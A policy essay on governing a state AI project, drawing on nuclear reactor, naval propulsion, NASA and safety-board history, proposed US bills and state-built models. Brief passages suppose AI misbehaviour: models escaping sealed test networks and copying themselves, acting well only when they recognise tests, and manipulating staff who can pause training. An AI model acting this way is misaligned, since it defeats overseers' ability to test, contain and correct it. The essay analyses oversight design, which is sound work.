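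Hausman suggests that the owners were protecting their profits. A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so its owner loses money every day it is shut. At $40 per megawatt-hour, for example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day, so an owner who skips maintenance to save $100,000 could lose that saving in under three hours of downtime. The utilities had less reason to avoid shutdowns, because regulators let them recover their costs from customers. In this respect, the utilities were more like a GOCO laboratory than the profit-seeking owners were.

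The economic model in which a contractor cuts costs too far assumes that the contractor pays little for the damage. Hausman's result is consistent with that model, since the reactors' owners did pay for a common kind of safety failure. It is evidence against the simpler belief that anyone seeking a profit will run a dangerous site badly.

Other economists have questioned the size of the effect. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods for unplanned shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to them in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results do not suggest that profit made the reactors more dangerous. The benefits may also depend on the country. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied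 how reliably reactors ran around the world after similar reforms and found the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

Hausman also warns that the risk of a catastrophe matters far more than the number of small fires, but nobody can measure it directly. An owner whose liability is limited has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the whole company is worth. Her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe reactor. An owner who already plans to shut a plant may see little point in repairing it.

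AI companies lack some of these incentives. A reactor that fails stops earning money, but a model that behaves dangerously in a test can stay on sale, and no American regulator has general authority to withdraw it. If a regulator had that authority and used it, companies would have a financial reason to find problems early. Changing the owner without creating that authority would leave out what probably made the reactors safer.

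### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks they have become the dominant way to talk about AI, and cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the race to develop it "Manhattan Project 2". One of her objections is that a president who launches a missile directly causes the deaths that follow, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that millions of people can use, and most of the danger comes from what some of them later do with it.

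Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much power. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, which members of Congress have tried to change. She sees a similar problem when a single chief executive decides whether to release a powerful model, and she wants the government to have more time to deal with the risks.

Other critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons for different reasons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that export controls can limit the missiles and aircraft that deliver a bomb, but little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, thinks people choose historical comparisons partly because they are comforting. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so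 comparing AI to the arms race suggests that this will end well too. Los Alamos could mislead readers in the same way, because the laboratory's survival through decades of poor security may owe something to luck.

These criticisms most weaken arguments that depend on the physical nature of the bomb. Guards can count plutonium and notice when some is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Los Alamos could also stop its most hazardous work for months without losing customers to a competitor. Its operators did not also sell warheads commercially, so the history provides little evidence about the conflict of interest an AI company would have.

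The lessons about managing people and contracts are much less specific to nuclear work. Los Alamos kept most of its workforce when the operator changed, and with it many of its habits. An AI laboratory would do the same if the government replaced the company at the top but needed the same researchers. A fee small enough for taxpayers to accept could not come close to covering the damage from a serious accident, whether with waste or software. The mistake at Y-12, where officials knew about a fault but thought someone else had to fix it, could also happen at any other site. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks, and these domestic failures are the part of nuclear history most relevant to that task.

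No one yet knows whether private, contracted or public AI laboratories are safest. To find out, a regulator would have to collect the same information from all of them: how often an outside team managed to take the weights, how many agents escaped from tests, how many required tests managers skipped, and how long each problem took to fix. Penalties for hiding incidents would have to be much harsher than those for reporting them, because otherwise laboratories that reported honestly would look more dangerous than those that hid incidents.

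If the government then changed the ownership or contract at some laboratories before others, researchers could compare them much as Hausman compared reactors, although the results would be less certain because there are only a handful of frontier companies. Hausman also had years of data from before the sales. For researchers to have similar data on AI companies, Congress would need to require the companies to start reporting incidents well before it decided who should own them. Nobody could reconstruct reliable figures afterwards, just as GAO could not work out what the 2004 shutdown had cost.

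## Who can stop the work on safety grounds

When the director of Los Alamos stopped almost all work there in 2004, he had no launch date to meet, and the government kept funding the lab. The head of a state-backed frontier project would probably have a deadline, a Chinese competitor and a president who wanted results. A charter can easily give someone the authority to stop work on safety grounds, but it is harder to ensure that this person would dare to use it a week before the deadline, and that nobody with more at stake could quietly reverse the decision. The US government has faced the same problem with reactors, warheads and spacecraft, and has tried several solutions.

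### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to license them and to help the industry grow. Two years later a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's expert advisers wrote that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners issued the construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advisers' letter private. In 1957 Congress gave the advisers a permanent legal status and required the commission to publish their reports. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though without harming the public.

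Even after the advice was published, Milton Shaw, the official in charge of developing new reactors, controlled much of the budget for the safety research behind it. He gave priority to a new type of reactor over studying the types that companies were already building. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assumptions about emergency cooling. The regulators depended for evidence on a colleague who had other uses for the money. An AI project would have the same problem if the head of model training decided how many chips the safety testers got.

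Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Its licensing staff moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while its research and weapons work went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old commission's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

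The split also left a gap, because Congress gave the NRC no power over most of the government's own reactors and weapons plants. The Energy Department went on making warheads and judging the safety of its own weapons plants. Congress could easily repeat this with AI by creating a strict regulator for companies while letting a secret state project judge its own safety.

### One engineer with both jobs

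Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, never separated the two jobs. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 30 years, holding posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. When he left in 1982, President Reagan put the arrangement into an executive order, which Congress later made law. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The director serves for eight years, unless the secretaries of energy and the navy agree that circumstances call for a shorter or longer term.

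The director answers to the Energy Department for reactor safety as well as to the Navy, so an admiral who wants a submarine at sea sooner cannot simply overrule the director. The director is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal, including the training of its crew, and so cannot blame another office when something goes wrong. Contractors run the programme's laboratories, but the director's own engineers check their work, and the director's representatives at the shipyards report directly to headquarters.

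The US naval reactor programme has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy built its nuclear submarines in a hurry to catch up, and had several reactor accidents. Eight sailors on the submarine K-19 died of radiation within weeks of a cooling failure in 1961. Both programmes were military, secret and state-owned, so the difference probably came from engineering standards and how much each navy let its schedule override them.

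An AI project would struggle to copy this success. Rickover's engineers understood the physics of their reactors and refined similar designs for decades, whereas AI researchers cannot yet predict what a larger model will be able to do. The arrangement also depends heavily on one person. Rickover's friends in Congress made him very hard to remove, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from a contractor. Technical ability also did not guarantee that an official with both jobs would put safety research first, since Milton Shaw had trained under Rickover and did not do so.

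Even Naval Reactors sends new reactor designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its expert advisers for review, but neither can veto them. An AI project director with powers like those of the head of Naval Reactors would need reviewers at least as good, and it would be safer if they had a veto.

### NASA and the countdown

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times to get the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, but mission managers turned them down. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

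The managers were under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and had a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board that investigated the accident found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally have to show that a spacecraft is safe to fly, but those who worried about the foam had to show that Columbia was unsafe. They could not show this without the photographs that managers had refused to request.

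NASA had strengthened the role of its safety staff after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but they relied on the shuttle programme for much of their money. The investigators looked at Naval Reactors as a model and called for an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide every request for an exception. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

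NASA set up such an authority and restructured it in 2006, shortly before a dispute over a shuttle launch. That June, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recorded a "no-go" for the launch because foam might still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would worsen schedule pressure later. The two men accepted his decision, and the shuttle flew safely in July.

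A shuttle could survive a bad decision many times before one killed its crew, so the safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right. But the process was much better than in 2003, because the objections reached the top before the launch and everyone knew who had rejected them and why. Even after the reform, the person responsible for the schedule still made the final decision. That may be acceptable when the risk falls on a few volunteers who understand it, but an AI accident could harm millions of people who never agreed to it.

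### A board that can only advise

In 1988, Congress partly closed the gap left in 1974 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has up to five members, and its staff inspect the Energy Department's weapons sites. It cannot fine anyone or close a building, but it sends formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them.

Advice can still have an effect. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire at Los Alamos's plutonium building could expose the public to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of radiation. The secretary accepted the board's recommendation, and the laboratory strengthened the building. But the board depends on the department for access, and its oversight did not prevent the 2014 waste-drum accident.

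In May 2018, the department issued an order restricting that access. The order limited the board's role largely to dangers beyond a site's boundary, which left out many risks to workers. It also let the department withhold drafts and other documents from before a decision, and required contractors to clear their answers to the board with federal officials. The department said it wanted to clarify roles and speak with a single voice. The board's members unanimously objected that the order conflicted with the law.

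Congress sided with the board in December 2019 and strengthened its legal right to information, and the department replaced the order in 2020. Congress took 19 months to act, which is reasonable for a dispute about buildings that stand for 50 years, but an AI project could train several generations of models in that time. A safety board for AI would need a default in its favour. For example, the law could suspend the project's permission to train whenever it withheld information from the board.

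The board also had enemies inside. In 2017 its own chairman, Sean Sullivan, suggested to the White House that the government abolish it.

### When governments regulate governments

A safety board with the power to issue orders might still find it harder to punish a public agency than a company. The best evidence comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), a study of environmental law by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro. It compared public and private facilities that had to obey the same rules, using records on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

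| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| **Power plants and hospitals** | 9% more likely to break the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation |
| **Water utilities** | 14% more health violations, and 29% more likely to break monitoring rules |
| **Penalties for clean-air violations** | 20% less likely to be fined |
| **Penalties for drinking-water violations** | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

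Konisky and Teodoro attribute the difference to incentives. A company that has to install a filter can raise its prices or accept a lower profit. A city utility has to ask voters or politicians for the money, and may find it easier to ask the same politicians to make the regulator back off. Penalties also work less well on a public body, because taxpayers pay the fines and no regulator can put a city's water supply out of business.

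The public facilities may have differed from the private ones in ways the study could not measure, such as the age of their pipes. Most also belonged to local governments and were not secret. A federal AI project would be even harder to regulate, because its regulator and its managers could work for the same president. The Justice Department has long argued that one executive agency cannot sue another, since the president can settle their disputes.

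A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory may help on safety because prosecutors can charge the contractor. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where the contractor Rockwell made plutonium parts for the Energy Department. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors did not charge the department, which had supervised the plant. Punishing the contractor may therefore let the officials who set its deadlines go unpunished.

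### A design for an AI project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse drew on several of these institutions for her 2025 plan for a central AI project. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project. Her main proposal for making one safer is a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal power to block work.

Appointments to the AI board could follow the model of the nuclear safety board, where the president nominates members, the Senate confirms them, no more than three of the five can belong to the same party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. Congress would go beyond that model by making the AI board's decisions binding. The AI board would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as the contractors on site.

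At set checkpoints, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the board:

- before the main training run begins
- after that run, but before further training that refines the model
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Work would stop unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue, which reverses the burden of proof the Columbia engineers faced. The board could also approve a model for one purpose, such as testing security software, and not for others.

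Danger may appear between checkpoints, so any member of the technical staff could have a training run paused at once by contacting a designated senior colleague. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. The colleague who carries out the pause should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the board and a senior official would hear about it within a few more hours, and a longer pause would need approval at a higher level. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

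Some concerns build up slowly, and an employee may not have enough evidence to stop a run. The plan includes a dissent channel for these concerns, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people outside the employee's chain of command reviews a technical disagreement. Employees could appeal the panel's decision, and could remain anonymous by having someone else present their argument. Anonymity matters because officials at some agencies have retaliated against dissenters despite rules against it. Both contractors and civil servants could use the channel.

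Managers also need to hear about new abilities before those abilities become dangerous. The technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and how efficiently researchers use it. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

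An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this team to only assess risk, because people who also choose how much risk to accept may skew the estimate to fit their choice, much as the regulators' colleague could once steer the research on reactor safety. She suggests a special inspector general for the audits, because ordinary government auditors probably lack the technical skill.

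### Where the design could fail

A spy or an employee who opposed the project could use the power to pause work to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but a request might come too late if a model could escape within minutes. She prefers to let staff pause work immediately and require senior approval for pauses longer than about an hour.

Short pauses would be cheap. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and lasts 100 days, so each hour costs about $417,000. If 500 people each paused work needlessly once every 50 years, there would be ten false alarms a year, or about three during the run. If each pause lasted an hour, the total cost would be a little over $1 million, or 0.1% of the budget. Training runs also stop regularly for other reasons. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware.

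Staff who can pause the run are more likely to use that power too rarely than to abuse it. A saboteur could pause the run every hour, but would soon attract attention. Los Alamos employees hid accidents from managers, and a researcher who stopped a famous project over a false alarm might fear missing the next promotion. Managers could make pausing feel normal by holding drills. They could also publish the number of pauses internally and treat a long period with none as a warning.

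The president's power over appointments is a more serious weakness. A president who wanted speed could nominate experts who thought the danger was small, and could easily find qualified ones because AI researchers disagree so much about how large the danger is. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that publishing machine-learning papers does not make someone an expert on catastrophic risk. Congress could ask an outside body for a list of candidates, but whoever wrote the list would then have much of the power over appointments.

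Existing members may not be secure either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. The administration argues that the Constitution lets a president remove the heads of such agencies at will. If so, a president could remove members of an AI safety board before their fixed terms ended.

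The board would also find it hard to keep to technical questions. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board judge whether a model was safe to train or use and leave decisions about China to others. She admits that there is no clear line between the two. A member who believed that China was a month behind might accept a weaker safety case without mentioning China in the decision.

Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. For a reactor, engineers can combine the failure rates of tested parts. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years and the backup pump independently fails one time in 100, both should fail together about once in 10,000 years, which is the NRC's limit for a large core meltdown. AI testers have no such rates for a model's plans or motives. Their tests also may not be independent, because a model that recognises when someone is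 testing it could behave well in all of them.

It is easier to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that it will run only on a sealed network under close watch. Such arguments could get early models through the checkpoints, but they would fail for the most capable systems, which the project exists to build. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore accepts that pauses are likely to be necessary, perhaps for as long as the research takes.

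This makes the design honest but politically fragile. If the board refused every safety case for two years, the president and Congress would be tempted to weaken its standard or bypass it. The board would be in a stronger position if Congress had already agreed on what the staff and computers would do during a long pause. For example, they could work on the missing safety methods, which would also keep researchers from leaving.

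### Checks from outside

In late 2026, most proposed checks on frontier AI applied to companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
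| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **Main control** | Federal safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a release | A developer needs approval before each release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

SAFE AI would have the strongest controls. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which neither a release licence nor a later audit guarantees. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate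 danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other rules would not apply for 18 months.

The sponsors of SAFE AI were still asking experts for comments on a draft, while Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. FRONTIER began in July as a bipartisan bill, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined the revised bill.

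The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most advanced models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

None of these bills would reliably bind a government project unless Congress clearly required federal agencies to comply. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that federal sites in Kentucky, including an Atomic Energy Commission plant, did not need state pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly required them. Congress changed the law the next year. The three AI bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but states would also need clear authorization from Congress to apply those laws to a federal laboratory.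 It would be much easier to apply them to a contractor or company.

Even with clear wording, the commerce secretary would have to block a project that the president had ordered another secretary to finish. The president could fire either secretary for refusing an order. A government project would therefore need a regulator outside the president's direct control, or a requirement that Congress be told of every order to overrule a regulator.

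The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the likely tester, already has trouble staying independent. In November, its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre may also be too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement will be effective only if the centre can keep pace with every frontier release. Because there are only about five leading laboratories to test, the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. That advantage would mostly disappear if the government also owned the laboratory being tested.

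The administration has its own approval process, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The administration could also easily waive unpublished rules for a favoured project.

Two companies have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the non-profit METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, describing its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

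Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR's main power is to publish. Embedded evaluators should still learn of problems sooner than the auditors that six companies are to hire by the end of 2026, according to Stan. In a state project, the evaluators would need security clearances, and officials could prevent them from publishing their findings by classifying them. Congress would therefore have to give the evaluators a right to report to its own cleared staff.

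### Two days before a deadline

Suppose a tester finds on a Saturday that a new model broke out of a sealed network and copied itself to other machines in three of 20 attempts. The tester is not sure whether a fault in the test helped the model. On Monday the project is due to give the model to hundreds of its own researchers, and the president plans to announce it.

| | Government-owned, contractor-operated | Run by the government itself | Companies under public direction |
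|---|---|---|---|
| **Who learns of it by Monday** | The contractor's managers, and the sponsor if the contract requires quick notice | The project's director and probably the department's leaders | The company's managers, and perhaps embedded evaluators |
| **Who can halt** | The laboratory director or the sponsor | The project's director or anyone above | The company's managers or board |
| **Who can overrule a halt** | The sponsor and the president, though they cannot easily make the contractor's staff continue | The department's head or the president | The chief executive or the board; the government can only apply pressure |

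At the contractor's laboratory, the best protection is to require a federal official's signature before anyone uses the model. The laboratory director may hesitate to report a doubtful result if part of the fee depends on meeting Monday's deadline, but the official will ask for the test results before signing. The energy secretary could overrule the official or appoint a more willing one. If the contractor then refused to continue, the government would still own the weights but might not find another team able to run the model by Monday.

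If the government runs the project itself, a tester's warning could reach senior officials faster than under the other structures, but they could also order staff to ignore it faster. The tester's manager, the project's director and the secretary all work for the president, who could reverse a halt with a phone call. An inspector general could investigate afterwards but not stop the launch. Secrecy might keep most of Congress from hearing about the warning.

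At a company in December 2026, the chief executive could go ahead even if every safety researcher objected. An embedded evaluator might see the result and publish a warning later. Federal officials might not know about the test. Even if they did, they would have no general power to stop the company from using the model internally. They also couldn't easily make the company continue if the chief executive decided to wait, which is the main safety advantage of leaving the company in charge. Under SAFE AI, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order, but would first have to learn of the result and believe it.

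In any of the three arrangements, Hastings-Woodhouse's board would keep the model from going to the researchers on Monday unless a supermajority had accepted its safety case. The team would have to explain the three escapes, rather than the tester having to prove that the model was dangerous. If the team could not explain them in two days, it would miss the deadline.

The president might then try to change the board. Suppose three of its five members want to proceed and two do not. If the law requires approval by two-thirds of the members in office, the president could dismiss the two opponents and the remaining three could approve the model immediately. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, those three would be one vote short, and the president would need the Senate to confirm a new member.

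## Whether a state project can keep technical competence

A safety board can reject a weak safety case only if its members can recognise one, and that takes a different skill from training a model. Building frontier systems probably takes hundreds of people who can design a training run, keep tens of thousands of chips working together and work out why a model has stopped improving. Board members have to run their own tests and understand the results without relying on the builders to explain them.

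A contractor at a GOCO laboratory can hire engineers outside many of the federal pay rules, but its government sponsor must follow those rules when hiring people to evaluate the work, so the evaluators may be less able than the engineers they check. A project that the government runs itself employs both groups and could quickly move a good engineer from building to evaluating. That engineer would then be judging former teammates for the same boss, and after a forced takeover there might be few engineers left to move. Where companies keep ownership, they already employ the builders, so the government has to recruit only evaluators, who depend on the companies for access to the models unless Congress gives them a right to it. Naval Reactors, whose headquarters engineers can check its contractors' work, shows that a government can have competent evaluators, at least for a technology that changes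 slowly.

### What a researcher costs

Most federal specialists are on a 15-grade pay scale. Its top salary in expensive areas is $197,200, and the highest steps in Dallas already reach that limit, according to the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists a maximum of $228,000 for senior scientists. For a few critical posts, an agency can get permission to pay as much as a cabinet secretary earns, $253,100 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), and the president can approve more.

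The national laboratories have more freedom over pay but don't use much of it. In 2025 the law let contractors charge the government up to $671,000 for one employee's pay, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Livermore has recently advertised machine-learning research jobs at roughly $140,000 to $220,000.

AI companies pay far more than the US government. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than six times the top salary for a senior federal scientist.

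The government could afford to match this pay for a small team. Paying 500 people $1.5 million each would cost $750 million a year, less than a tenth of the roughly $8 billion that the Energy Department's Office of Science receives, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The obstacles are the legal limit on federal pay, which Congress could remove, and the politics of paying a civil servant several times the president's $400,000 salary.

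Security clearances cause delays that a higher salary cannot fix. In early 2025, even the fastest 90% of top-secret cases took about eight months on average, long enough for an AI company to release one or two new models. Recruits could do unclassified work while they wait, but a secret project might not have much of it.

Nationality rules also shrink the pool. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States, judging by where they took their first degrees. Some of the Chinese researchers will have become US citizens since then. For the others, the rules tightened in April 2025, when a law began barring citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the nuclear weapons laboratories unless they are permanent residents or have a waiver.

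AI tools for a researcher may now cost more than employing the researcher. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, so 500 researchers would need $300 million of AI a year. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, while a government laboratory would have to buy access as a customer. AI companies' standard terms also forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model. A state project would therefore have to negotiate special terms with its rivals or use weaker tools.

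Computing is the largest expense. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations and cost around $490 million. Companies rarely publish such figures. The number of calculations in the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and at that pace the largest run at the end of 2026 would take between 3 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷. These figures leave out failed experiments. A government that wanted to own the data centre would also need tens of billions of dollars before training anything.

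### Models that states have built

Governments have already paid for some large models. The computation used to train each one is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

The Energy Department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. In 2023 its researchers released FORGE, a family of models trained on scientific articles. The largest had 26 billion parameters and the data contained 257 billion tokens, so training it took about 4 × 10²² calculations. Training Grok 4 took roughly 12,000 times as many. The same year, Oak Ridge engineers tested a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of the laboratory's graphics processors, but only to measure how fast the training ran.

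The weapons laboratories went to a company for a leading model. In 2025 Los Alamos began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, one of its supercomputers.

Switzerland has gone further and built its own model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Staff at these institutions did the work, using a public supercomputer, Alps. The wider programme received about CHF 20 million in federal research money. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It was about as good at general language tasks as a model of the same size that Meta released for free in July 2024, but weaker at mathematics and coding.

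Abu Dhabi has spent more. Its government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which employs its own researchers, recruited from around the world. In 2023 the institute's Falcon models led a popular ranking of models that anyone could download. The institute trained the largest, Falcon 180B, on computers rented from Amazon, and in 2024 it promised $300 million to a foundation for developing Falcon further. MBZUAI, a state-founded university in the same city, released a reasoning model in 2025 built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Then, in December 2025, it released K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch.

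| Model | Owner | Operator | Calculations | Distance from the best models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FORGE (2023)** | US Energy Department | UT-Battelle, a contractor | 4 × 10²² | A specialised science model that never competed with them |
| **Falcon 180B (2023)** | Abu Dhabi government | The institute's own staff, on rented computers | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | More than three years; it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 |
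| **Apertus 70B (2025)** | Swiss public universities | The universities and the national supercomputing centre | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | More than two years |
| **K2-V2 (2025)** | State-founded university in Abu Dhabi | The university's own institute | About 5 × 10²⁴ | At least a year and a half; it approached an Alibaba model of April 2025 |

A shortage of computing power explains much of this. Training Apertus took about 6 million hours of chip time. At the same speed per chip, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of Alps's roughly 10,000 chips for nearly five years. Livermore's El Capitan would need about 14 months, during which it could not run any warhead simulations.

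But computing power cannot explain all of it. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than half as many as Apertus took, yet it was much better than Apertus at coding and mathematics. Part of the difference came from deliberate choices by the Swiss team, which left out websites that had opted out of AI training and covered more than 1,000 languages. The rest probably came from Moonshot's work before and after the main run, such as testing designs and training the model further on hard problems, which takes experienced people as well as chips.

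Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had money and few restrictions on pay or nationality, yet it had trouble keeping people. Several engineers behind its first Falcon models left in 2023 to found a start-up, Adaptive ML. The institute's later releases have mostly been small models that run on modest hardware. It may have chosen small models because they suited its customers, so this is only weak evidence that the departures reduced its technical competence.

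These builders have shown that a state can produce a competent model with staff outside the leading AI companies. No state has yet kept up with those companies for several generations of models, but none of these builders had a leading company's budget, so their record does not show that a state would fail if it spent as much.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It brings together 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The Energy Department leads it and has set 26 challenges, from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records.

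In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. Some of the organisations already had projects with the department's laboratories, while others had only expressed interest.

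The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. The consortium has working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics, and RTI International, a non-profit research organisation, runs the office that administers it (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). By July its members included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. That month, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in support.

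The commitments include computing time, cloud credits, scientific expertise, some cash and access to the companies' general-purpose AI models. In return, as IFP explains, members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. The laboratories contribute things that companies cannot easily buy, such as particle accelerators, decades of experimental results and scientists who know how to interpret them.

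Much of the $800 million is therefore not money the department could spend on a training run. A cloud credit may also cost the company less than its face value. The department's own awards are similar in size, with $320 million for a shared platform of data, models and computing, and up to $294 million for teams working on the challenges. It also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, but the House signalled it would not provide the extra money.

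IFP supports the programme but wants it narrower. Genesis has 26 goals, whereas the Manhattan Project had one. Off-the-shelf chatbots will not be enough for many of the challenges, so teams will need to build specialised models. IFP advises the department to think carefully before supporting any new model, since companies have led even in AI for science. It sees a case for models that others can download and study, that draw on the laboratories' special knowledge, or that give government scientists practice in modern methods.

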